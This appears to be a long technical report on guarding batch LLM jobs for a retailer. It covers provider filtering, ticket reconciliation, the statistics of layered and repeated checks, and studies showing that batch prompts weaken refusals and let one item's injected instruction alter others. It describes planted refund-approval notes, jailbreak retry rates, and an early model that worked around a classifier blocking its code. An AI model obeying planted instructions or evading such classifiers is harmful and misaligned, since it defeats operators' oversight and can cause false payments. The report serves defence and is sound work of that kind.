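Anthropic doesn't mention safety classifiers in its batch guide either. Several of its current models include classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes such a refusal as a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal". In a batch, Anthropic marks a result as "errored" only when the request produced no message. If the classifiers also run on batch requests, a refused ticket would probably count as "succeeded", even though its summary might be empty.

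| Provider | Filtering of batch records, according to the provider | How failures appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not mentioned in the batch guide | Failed and expired requests go to a separate error file |
| Azure OpenAI | Content filters on the batch deployment | Failed requests go to a separate error file |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned in the batch guide | Each result is marked succeeded, errored, cancelled or expired |
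| Google Gemini | Safety settings in each request, for prompt and reply | Each result is either a response or an error |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not mentioned in the batch guide; unclear for account-level guardrails | Not specified in the batch guide |

A scan at upload also misses text that arrives while the job is running. The tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, work inside batch jobs, so a web page with planted instructions could reach the model without passing through the retailer's gateway. Google allows its search tool in batch requests too. The retailer can leave these tools out because its summaries don't need them.

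### Account-level guardrails on Bedrock

Amazon doesn't make clear whether a guardrail that an administrator has made compulsory for a Bedrock account also covers batch jobs. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, such a guardrail applies to "all inference API calls". That arguably includes batch jobs, since AWS's *CreateModelInvocationJob* defines a batch job as one that invokes a model on multiple prompts.

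However, AWS names only four calls for testing the enforcement, all of them live. The same four appear in the preview documentation, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference* doesn't mention guardrails. The broad wording suggests that batch jobs are covered, but a retailer shouldn't rely on it without first running a ticket known to violate the guardrail through a real batch job.

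A gateway may not help here, because Bedrock reads batch files from S3, Amazon's storage service. If the retailer's code writes the file straight to S3, the gateway never receives it. The retailer can instead use ApplyGuardrail, Amazon's call for running a guardrail on a piece of text, to check each ticket before writing the file and each summary after the batch job finishes. AWS charges for guardrails by the amount of text and the number of safeguards, so checking tickets and summaries costs more than checking tickets alone.

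### Reconciling 10,000 tickets

Suppose the retailer uploads its 10,000 tickets through LiteLLM. The guardrails pass 9,940 unchanged, mask 45 and block 15, including ticket 6,204. LiteLLM submits the remaining 9,985 tickets to the provider, which answers 9,970 and returns errors for the other 15, none of which is a masked ticket.

The output file therefore lacks 30 tickets, but the gateway reports only 15 dropped records and the provider reports only 15 failures, so staff could easily mistake them for the same 15 tickets. The provider's totals don't reveal the mistake. According to Anthropic's *creating message batches*, for example, the counts for each status always add up to the number of requests in the batch, but here that number would be 9,985 because the provider never received the other 15.

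The retailer needs to compare identifiers, starting from the file it wrote before the upload. Let *U* be the set of identifiers in that file, *D* those that the gateway dropped, *A* those with an answer and *E* those with an error. Every ticket should be in exactly one of the last three sets:

*U* = *D* ∪ *A* ∪ *E*, with no overlaps, so 10,000 = 15 + 9,970 + 15.

If an identifier is in *U* but in no other set, its ticket was lost. If it is in both *D* and *A*, the gateway blocked the ticket but the provider still answered it, perhaps because another program submitted it directly. Checking only the totals can miss such faults, since a duplicate ticket offsets a missing one and the total is still 10,000.

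| Status | Tickets | Where the identifier appears | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from the original text | 9,925 | Output file | Check the summary, then release it |
| Answered from masked text | 45 | Output file and gateway report | Check the summary, then release it with a note that the text was masked |
| Provider error | 15 | Error file | Correct the request or retry it |
| Dropped by the gateway | 15 | Gateway report | Move the ticket to quarantine |

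The code has to read both the output file and the error file from the provider. Microsoft's sample code in the Azure guide opens the error file only if there is no output file, so a retailer that copied it would read the 9,970 answers but not the list of 15 errors. The retailer couldn't rely on the job's status to reveal the errors, because the same guide shows jobs marked "completed" in which one of three requests had failed.

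### When a missing row counts as "no problem found"

Suppose each summary includes a field that marks the ticket as suspicious or not. In the morning, another program sends suspicious tickets to staff and the rest to the agent. For each ticket it runs `suspicious.get(ticket_id, False)`, which looks up the ticket's mark and returns `False` if there is no entry. A programmer might write it this way so that one missing row doesn't crash the run.

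Ticket 6,204 has no row because the guardrail blocked it, so the program treats it as not suspicious and puts it in the agent's queue. The agent opens the ticket with `read_ticket` and gets the planted note in full. If the guardrail had missed the note, the model might have marked the ticket as suspicious, which is the only way a ticket in this pipeline reaches a human reviewer.

The same lookup would clear all 10,000 tickets if the job never ran. Golait (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI Global Batch* that about 60 Azure jobs were stuck at validation, the oldest for some 113 hours. If an OpenAI job runs out of time, the customer still gets the completed answers, while Google returns no results for a job that expires after 48 hours.

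A row can also be present but useless. Garcia (2025) submitted 175 requests to Azure and reported in *OpenAI batch Job Error* that some replies were little more than stray characters and line breaks. The example in the post had status code 200, which normally indicates success. Anthropic's batch jobs can return a reply with the stop reason "pause_turn", which means the model hasn't finished and the customer must send a follow-up request.

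The retailer can avoid these errors by giving every ticket the status "hold" before the upload. A ticket leaves "hold" only when the output has a row for its identifier, the reply ended normally, the summary has the expected fields and any later check has passed. An outage will therefore leave the whole queue on hold, but for an overnight job this usually means a delay of a few hours.

### Checking results and quarantining tickets

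LiteLLM scans the file at upload, before the summaries exist, so the retailer needs a separate check on the summaries before anything reads them. One option is OpenAI's moderation model, which accepts batch jobs. Each batch file can contain requests to only one model, so the retailer must run moderation as a second job after the summary job, which may take up to another 24 hours. The moderation model looks for harmful content in general, so the retailer would still need a rule that compares claimed approvals with its own records.

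Live checks finish sooner if several run at once. At the speed of Matsuzaki's fastest check, running 20 in parallel would process 9,970 summaries in about 12 minutes, if the guard service allowed that rate. The summaries should stay where the agent can't read them until the checks have finished.

The 15 dropped tickets should go into a quarantine file with their original text, the name of the guardrail that dropped them and the time. If an employee spends three minutes on each, the review takes 45 minutes a night, and some will be false alarms from customers who only want a refund. Quarantine also creates another copy of text that may contain personal data, so the retailer needs to restrict access to the file and delete it after a set period.

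"Blocked" and "never inspected" need separate labels because a person should review blocked tickets, while uninspected ones should go back through the guardrail once it is working again. LiteLLM's report may not distinguish them, so the retailer could record the guardrail's response for each ticket or check the guard service's logs for an outage during the upload. Uploading a small test file with the guard switched off would show whether LiteLLM refuses the file or reports dropped records.

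### Retrying without duplicates

Only some of the provider's 15 errors are worth retrying unchanged. Anthropic says customers have to correct invalid requests before resubmitting them but can retry server errors directly. Requests that expired before reaching the model can also go into a new job. Sending a refused request to the same model again will probably produce another refusal, so Anthropic suggests retrying on another of its models. The retailer should then record which model wrote the summary, because it may not have tested that model on its tickets.

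Retries should pass through the gateway again. If the code sends the original ticket straight to the provider, a phone number that the gateway masked the first time goes out unmasked. The code should also never automatically retry a blocked ticket, because repeated attempts increase the chance that a borderline one gets through.

Creating the job can also go wrong. If the connection drops just after the retailer's code submits a job request, the code can't determine whether the provider received it. A second attempt might start a duplicate job, with a second bill and two summaries for each ticket. Bedrock accepts a unique token with the request and, according to Datadog's *aws_bedrock_model_invocation_job*, ignores a later request with the same token without returning an error. For providers without such a token, the code can list recent jobs before retrying. It should also store each summary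 under the ticket's identifier, so that a duplicate can't trigger a second refund.

### When an agent reads the results

Reconciliation confirms that each summary belongs to the right ticket, but a stranger wrote the ticket's text, so a summary with the correct identifier and a normal ending can still contain a false approval. The agent's code should therefore treat summaries like any other tool result by checking them for planted instructions and never accepting them as authority for a payment.

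The retailer could reduce the risk by asking for an order number, a type of complaint from a fixed list and the amount requested, instead of a free-text summary. The output would then have no field for the false approval, and ordinary code could check the order number and amount. The agent would lose some detail that might help a genuine customer. On Bedrock, batch jobs don't support enforced output formats, so the retailer's code would have to reject any reply that doesn't match the format.

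The agent's tools must also apply the overnight decision on each ticket. Masking or dropping a ticket changes only the batch file, so `read_ticket` still returns the original text of all 60 affected tickets from the retailer's ticket system. The retailer can change that function to block quarantined tickets and mask the other 45 the same way as in the batch file.

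## What the arithmetic of repeated checks predicts

A guardrail that runs at the right moment on every ticket still makes mistakes, and their number grows with the length of the run and the size of the file. The error rates and delays for the retailer below are illustrative. Measured figures have a named source.

### False alarms over a long run

Suppose a step-level check wrongly flags a harmless tool call with probability *f*, and any flag stops the run. Each harmless call passes with probability 1 − *f*. If errors on different steps are independent, all *n* calls in a run pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

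1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At *f* = 1%, a four-step run on a harmless ticket stops 4% of the time, but a 50-step run stops 39% of the time. At *f* = 0.1%, a 50-step run stops 5% of the time. For this reason, *DreamGuard* (2026), which tests a guardrail for agents, counts errors by run, so a harmless run is a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step.

Errors within a run are unlikely to be independent, because the code resends the whole history at every step. If a customer's angry wording triggers the guard at step 3, the same wording is still in the input at step 4. Suppose all the false alarms come from the angriest tenth of tickets, where the guard flags 10% of calls. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of 50-step runs stop. The formula predicts too many interrupted runs when false alarms cluster like this.

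A retailer can avoid the assumption by measuring whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest score that each good run reached at any step and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of good runs would exceed it. By its formula, a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 good runs, and a 1% limit requires 299. The paper uses scores to predict whether an agent will complete its task correctly, but the method works with any score, including a guard's. It still assumes that future runs resemble the sample, and a higher threshold misses more attacks.

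Another method divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a bad run by their likelihood in a good run, and updates this ratio as the run continues. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 20. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the limit then holds however long the run lasts. This is exact only if the developer knows both likelihoods, which in practice have to be estimated from past runs.

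### Rare harm in a large file

With 100 planted notes in 10,000 tickets, as in the first section's example, fewer than a third of the guard's flags were right. If there are only 10, a guard that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tickets will flag 9 of the 10, plus about 100 of the other 9,990. Only about 8% of its 109 flags are right. If π is the share of tickets that are harmful and *r* the detection rate, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

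π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Catching all ten harmful tickets would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

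A published precision figure therefore means little without the share of harmful items in the test. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, 8.1% of the test runs were rogue. The best detector caught 95.4% of them with a false positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one ticket in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would make less than 2% of its alerts correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of what users send in real deployments, but the share may be far smaller in a queue of complaints about kettles.

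The expected numbers are the same whether or not the guard's errors are independent, but the variation from night to night is not. If one attacker files ten copies of the same note, the guard will probably catch all of them or none. It still catches nine on average, but the chance of missing all ten is about 10%, compared with one in ten billion if the misses were independent.

Reviewing 109 flags at three minutes each takes an employee about five and a half hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which accounts for reviewer fatigue, found that sending every action to a person was less safe than sending only some, and that the best share to send depended on how much the reviewer could handle.

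### Two checks on the same item

A second guard model might catch what the first one misses. If each misses a share *m* of harmful tickets and their misses are independent, both miss the same ticket with probability *m*². For *m* = 20% that is 4%. If the misses are correlated, the probability is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*),

where ρ is the correlation. It is 0 if a miss by one guard reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same tickets. At ρ = 0.5 the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the independent figure.

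Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. The table assumes that each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless tickets and that a flag from either guard blocks the ticket.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful tickets that both guards miss | Harmless tickets that at least one guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.99% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 1.74% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.50% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.00% |

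The retailer could instead block only when both guards flag a ticket. That removes most false alarms if the guards' errors are independent, but the pair misses 36% of harmful tickets. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, describes the same trade-off between blocking on any flag and blocking on a majority vote.

### How often guards miss the same things

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report the most direct measurements. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, by running an automated attack on each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests. Among the six safeguards that weren't guard models, requests that beat one tended to beat the others too, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

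Most of that overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, rather than from shared weaknesses, since two attacks on the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because it blocked almost everything and so had few misses that could overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on 800 shared attack prompts fits the formula better, because the formula describes checks that see the same text. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts. Two other safeguards, set to flag only 1% of ordinary text, blocked none, so both failed on every prompt.

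Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked combinations of safeguards. The six safeguards other than the guard model let 57% of attacks succeed when used together, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The predicted rate would have been 47% if only the requests that had beaten each of the six separately were counted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

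The seven safeguards combined refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, more than the 81% expected if their refusals were independent. When each safeguard was run separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one. Two of the safeguards change the prompt, which can cause refusals that neither would cause alone. The formula leaves out such interactions, so it suits checks that only read the text.

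Comparisons of newer models also show overlapping errors, though none measures ρ for the misses of two guards. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three guard models judged the same answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard and 0.47 to 0.48 for the other pairs. These figures include cases where both guards were right, so they can't be used as ρ. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that several injection detectors made different errors, but that those errors were concentrated in the same category of well-hidden attacks.

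Using a second guard from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more similar across developers as models become more capable.

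Evidence on false alarms points in the other direction. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models searching security logs for attacks rarely raised the same false alarm. In one set of 37 false alarms, only one came from two models and none from more. Requiring agreement would have removed nearly all of them, but the effect on missed attacks is unknown.

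Checks that use different information seem to work better together than two similar models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two separate classifiers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A retailer that rents its model usually can't read the model's activations, but it can combine a guard model with a rule that looks up the order total.

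### Retries

If a check catches each attempt with probability *c*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts passes is 1 − *c*ᵏ. For a check that catches 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. The same formula applies to scoring errors. If an evaluator wrongly labels 1% of failed attacks as successes, there is about a 60% chance that it mislabels at least one of 90 failed attempts.

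Published success rates for repeated injection attacks rise more slowly than this arithmetic predicts. The table compares tests of three Claude models, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Because the tests differ, the table can't be used to rank the models. The tests also measure how often attacks succeed, not how often a guard misses them.

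| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

A likely reason is that attacks differ in difficulty. Easy ones succeed early and add nothing later, while hard ones keep failing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this slows the rise of the average success rate even when attempts on each prompt are independent. In the extreme case, a guard always passes the same 10% of planted notes and always blocks the rest, so retrying doesn't help attackers.

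A formula with a fixed *c* underestimates the risk if an attacker or an agent trying to finish its task learns from each block, because each attempt then has a better chance than the one before. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that a classifier wrongly blocked while it was submitting code. The model ran the classifier locally, split the input to find what triggered the block, and worked around it.

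A retry can also get a different verdict because the surrounding text has changed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to harmless queries changed input guards' verdicts in about 14% of cases. An agent's failed call and the guard's feedback also add text to the history, which might have a similar effect.

Stopping the run after a set number of blocks limits how many times a planted refund can be attempted. If the run stops at the first block, the refund gets one attempt and passes 10% of the time. If it stops at the second, the refund gets up to two attempts. Waiting for more blocks lets more harmless runs finish, as this table shows for 50 steps, a 1% false positive rate and independent errors.

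| The run stops at | Harmless runs stopped | Chance that the planted refund passes |
|---|---|---|
| The first block | 39% | 10% |
| The second block | 9% | 19% |
| The third block | 1.4% | 27% |

Clustered false alarms undo most of that benefit. If they all come from the angriest tenth of tickets, as in the earlier example, stopping at the first block ends about 10% of harmless runs and waiting for a third still ends about 9%, so waiting mostly helps the attacker.

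*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design between these options. The guardrail gives the agent feedback and a limited number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history. The retailer would need to count blocks across a customer's tickets as well as within a run, or an attacker could get new attempts by filing the note again.

### Delay, and a cheap check before a costly one

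Two checks of 300 milliseconds on each of 30 steps add 2 × 0.3 × 30 = 18 seconds if they run in sequence. If both examine the same proposed call, they can run in parallel and add 9 seconds. A check on a tool's result can't start until the tool has run, so it can't overlap with the check on the call. Average delays add up whether or not the delays are independent. Blocked runs end early, which complicates measured times. In tests on safe tasks, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that guarded agents took between 0.91 and 20.4 times as long as an unguarded one.

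The retailer can save time by running a fast check on everything and a slow one only on what the fast check flags. If the fast check takes time *a*, the slow one takes *b*, and the fast check flags a share *e* of items, the average time per item is *a* + *eb*. With a 10-millisecond fast check that flags 10% of items, the 60 checks in a 30-step run take 2.4 seconds on average instead of 18. A suspicious run can still take 18 seconds or slightly more, since most of its steps may need both checks.

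An attack now gets through if either check passes it. If each check catches 90% of attacks, the two together catch 81% when their misses are independent and up to 90% when they miss the same attacks. Correlated misses therefore improve detection here, whereas they reduce it when either check can block an attack. The first check should have a low threshold for flagging, because its false alarms only trigger the second check.

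Suppose a cheap check catches 99% of harmful tickets and flags 10% of harmless ones, and a costly check then reads only the flagged tickets. As before, the costly check catches 90% of harmful tickets and flags 1% of harmless ones. It now reads about 1,010 tickets instead of 10,000, and the two checks together catch 8.9 of the ten harmful ones on average. If the checks' false alarms are independent, about ten harmless tickets remain flagged and precision is 47%. If the cheap check also flags every harmless ticket that the costly check would flag, about 100 remain and precision is 8% again.

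Cunningham and colleagues built such a system with a first classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second. The first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second and used about 77% of the total compute, as the formula predicts. The system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with their earlier single classifier, but a factor of three came from using a newer second-stage model. In a later version that ran on live traffic without affecting users, a probe that needed almost no extra compute sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

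The first check can also decide the clear cases, both safe and harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds and sends items that score between them to a language model that costs more to run, so widening the gap sends more items to that model. In one category tested in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a wider gap sent most items to the last stage and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

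Adding a second stage doesn't always improve much on lowering the first stage's threshold. In *CT0* (2026), an 8-millisecond check caught 88.9% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 6.7%. Sending uncertain cases, about 34% of inputs, to a language model raised these figures to 94.4% and 14.8%. Lowering the first check's threshold instead gave 95.5% and 16.2%, almost the same trade-off. Most of the test requests were harmful, so the share sent to the language model could be very different in a queue of ordinary tickets.

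## Experiments on batching and refusal

The formulas in the previous section give each ticket its own chance of getting past a check, but with batching, that chance may also depend on the other tickets in the batch. Experiments have found a much larger effect with batch prompting than with server-side batching. Models that almost never answered a harmful question on its own answered it more than 60% of the time when it shared a prompt with harmless ones. With server-side batching, where the server computes separate prompts together, refusals changed in about 0.16% of cases, as counted after manual review.

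The results differ because the model reads the other questions in batch prompting, whereas server-side batching mainly affects rounding.

### One harmful question among harmless ones

In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared asking a harmful question alone with asking it in the same prompt as several harmless ones. They tested three open models and three commercial ones on two public sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench (100 questions) and StrongREJECT (313). Three guard models classified the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two labelled it harmful.

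When the prompt contained only the question, the average rate of harmful replies was below 1% on both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. In a batch, it was 62% on JailbreakBench and 67% on StrongREJECT. The batch prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusal, so the table includes a run with those instructions and a single question.

| Model | JailbreakBench, question alone | JailbreakBench, alone with the instructions | JailbreakBench, batch with the instructions | StrongREJECT, batch with the instructions |
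|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 3% | 55% | 71% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 1% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | Not reported | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 1% | 52% | 41% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0% | 1% | 66% | 74% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | Not reported | 53% | 59% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the batch structure is the main cause, because the instructions alone had almost no effect. But they don't report results for a batch without the instructions. Their experiments therefore show that the combination is dangerous, but not how often a model would answer a harmful question in an ordinary batch.

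This matters for the retailer, whose overnight prompt tells the model to summarise tickets and doesn't discourage refusals. A customer also controls only one ticket in that prompt, whereas one person wrote everything in the experiment. The experiment is closer to a public chatbot that accepts long messages from anyone. The commercial model tests date from 11 April 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

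Prompt length doesn't explain the result. Kim and colleagues made Qwen's batch prompts more than four times as long by adding irrelevant text but no questions, and the rate of harmful replies went from 82% to 79%.

Ordinary tests of whether batching preserves accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. GPT-5.3-Chat solved 96.6% of a set of maths problems when it received them one at a time and 97.2% when it received them in batches.

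### A smaller reward gap

Kim and colleagues propose two causes. One concerns how developers train models to refuse. In preference training, developers reward the model for replies that people prefer, often using a reward model, a separate model that scores a reply to a given prompt. If a refusal scores well above a harmful answer, training pushes the model towards refusing.

For a batch with one harmful question, Kim and colleagues compared three replies. The model can refuse everything, refuse only the harmful question, or answer everything. They measured the reward gap,

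Δ*R* = *R*(safe reply) − *R*(reply that answers everything),

where *R* is the reward model's score and the safe reply is one of the two that refuse the harmful question. With four open reward models, both gaps shrank as the number of harmless questions grew. Beyond a certain number, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. Refusing only the harmful question could still score highest, but by a smaller margin.

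A plausible reason is that a reward model gives one score to the whole reply. If a reply answers nine questions correctly and one harmfully, the nine good answers may raise the score enough to offset the harmful one.

The reward models might also have scored batches strangely because they had rarely seen the format. Kim and colleagues tested this by keeping the format fixed and varying the harmful content. The gap still changed in line with the rate of harmful replies, so an unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation. However, the companies behind the commercial models don't publish the reward models they trained with, so the four open ones are only stand-ins.

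### A weaker refusal signal

The other proposed cause concerns what happens inside the model when it reads a batch. At each word, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found a direction in these numbers, the refusal vector, that is associated with refusing. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the activations at the end of a prompt pointed in that direction, using the cosine similarity

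*v* · *h* / (|*v*| |*h*|),

where *v* is the refusal vector and *h* the activations. A value near 1 means that they point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. The score fell as the batch grew and approached the level for harmless prompts.

To find where the signal weakened, Kim and colleagues trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. One used the activations at the end of the harmful question, and the other used those at the end of the whole prompt. Both were at least 99.5% accurate on single prompts. In batches, the probe at the end of the harmful question still gave that question a 91% probability of being harmful. The probe at the end of the prompt gave a probability of 85% for a batch of two questions and 17% for a batch of ten.

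The model therefore still had information about the harm at the question, but less of it at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write its reply. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that letting Qwen-3-8B reason before answering reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 82% to 65%. In an example they published, the model's reasoning labeled the question unsafe and included a plan to refuse, but the model answered it anyway.

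When a batch of ten contains one harmful question, a low score on the second probe doesn't prove that the model had lost the information it needed to refuse. Kim and colleagues trained that probe on single prompts, where "this prompt is harmful" and "this prompt contains a harmful question" mean the same thing. In the batch, the score may be low just because most of the prompt is harmless.

### Guard models miss more in a batch

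A separate guard model also misses more harmful questions if it reads the whole batch at once. Llama Guard 4 detected 92% of the harmful questions when each was alone and 27% when each was in a batch of nine. The detection rate fell from 69% to 43% for OpenAI's moderation model and from 37% to 19% for Azure AI Content Safety. Guard models also miss harm in long agent records, which a later section covers.

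Kim and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these guards. A developer could lower a guard's threshold to catch more harmful batches, but the experiment can't show how many harmless batches the guard would then block.

Checking each question before the developer's code joins them should avoid the loss, because Llama Guard 4 detects 92% of these questions when they are alone. Kim and colleagues didn't test this defence, so this is an inference from their single-question result.

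For the retailer, that means 20 guard calls for each prompt of 20 tickets. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless tickets, as in the first section's example, it has a 33% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless tickets. The retailer can remove any flagged tickets and send the rest. It couldn't do this by scanning the batch file if the scanner treats a line with 20 tickets as one record.

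The method needs a clear boundary between items. The retailer has one because its own code joins the tickets. If a chatbot user types several questions in one message, the developer has to split the message first, and might split it in the wrong place.

The replies also need to be checked one at a time. In the experiment, the guard models received the original harmful question along with the reply, and they flagged most harmful answers. Llama Guard 4 flagged about 90% of the replies that GPT-5.3-Chat classified as harmful. In a live system, nobody can tell in advance which question is harmful, but the system can separate the answers and check each one with its own question. Again, this is an inference, and the guard's false positive rate on harmless pairs would need testing.

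### Preference training on batches

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B on 500 batches that each contained one harmful question. They compared supervised training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised training, the model learns to imitate a good reply, which here refuses the harmful question and answers the rest. In DPO, each prompt is paired with a preferred reply and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

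The test batches were larger than those in the training data and contained different harmful questions and a different kind of harmless question. The rates below are averages over several prompt arrangements, so the starting figures are lower than in the earlier table.

| Model and test set | Before training | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
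| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4-14B, JailbreakBench | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B, StrongREJECT | 34.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

These models still answered harmless batches, so their low rates did not come from refusing every batch. On batches of maths problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.7% after DPO, while Phi's fell from 94.3% to 92.5%. However, maths problems look nothing like harmful requests. A harder test of over-refusal would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

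Kim and colleagues argue that DPO worked better because it restores the reward gap directly, whereas supervised training only makes the model familiar with batches. The results are consistent with this, but DPO also gave the model examples of what not to write, which supervised training did not. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reward gap from the effect of those examples.

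The refusal signal recovered only partly after DPO, although harmful replies had almost disappeared. It rose from 0.15 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the level for harmless prompts and 1 is the level for a single harmful prompt. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model will answer a harmful prompt.

Preference training requires access to the model's weights. A retailer that runs an open model could try it with a few hundred examples, but one that rents a commercial model depends on the provider to do it. Kim and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test whether an attacker who adapts to the training could get around it, and left that for future work.

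### When one ticket changes the answers to others

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the harm is in the answer to the harmful question, but a shared prompt also lets the text of one item alter the answers to the others. Yue and Yao (2025) studied this in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, using batches of five ordinary questions, one of which also contained an instruction aimed at every answer. Some instructions added content, such as a link to a phishing site. Others changed the answers themselves, for example by subtracting 1 from every number.

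The test used 8,000 batches, made by combining 150 such instructions with maths and reading-comprehension questions. The instruction took effect on 92.5% of the questions with GPT-4o and 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions that interfered with the reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on maths from 92% to 25%. Doubling the batch to ten questions made little difference for most models. These models are now old, and the test didn't use traffic from a real service, so the rates may not apply to a current system.

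No model refused a batch or warned that one item contained text meant to change the others. When Yue and Yao replaced the added content with hate speech, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell to 31%. The model resisted openly offensive text much more often than polite instructions like the note in ticket 6,204.

Batching also increases the number of tickets at risk. If 1% of the retailer's 10,000 tickets contain a planted note and the code groups tickets at random in prompts of 20, the chance that a prompt contains at least one note is

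1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

About 1,800 tickets would therefore be in a prompt that contains a planted note, compared with 100 if each ticket had its own prompt. Any of these notes could affect the other tickets in its prompt, though not every note would.

One of the two defences Yue and Yao tried was an instruction telling the model to treat every question independently. It reduced the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 46.2% on GPT-4o and from 69.8% to 0.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attack also tried to override that instruction, the rate rose again to 80.9% on GPT-4o but only to 1.7% on Claude. The instruction's effectiveness thus depends heavily on the model, so the retailer would have to test it on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

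The other defence was a probe that classifies a batch as attacked or clean from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On two small open models, the probe was 94% to 98% accurate on attack instructions that were in its training data, and about 92% to 93% accurate on new ones. Yue and Yao suggest processing the questions in a flagged batch one at a time.

A false alarm then requires some extra computing but doesn't block anyone's ticket. The retailer's 10,000 tickets make 500 prompts of 20. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts, the retailer resends roughly 500 tickets individually. That makes about 1,000 requests in total, compared with 10,000 without batch prompting.

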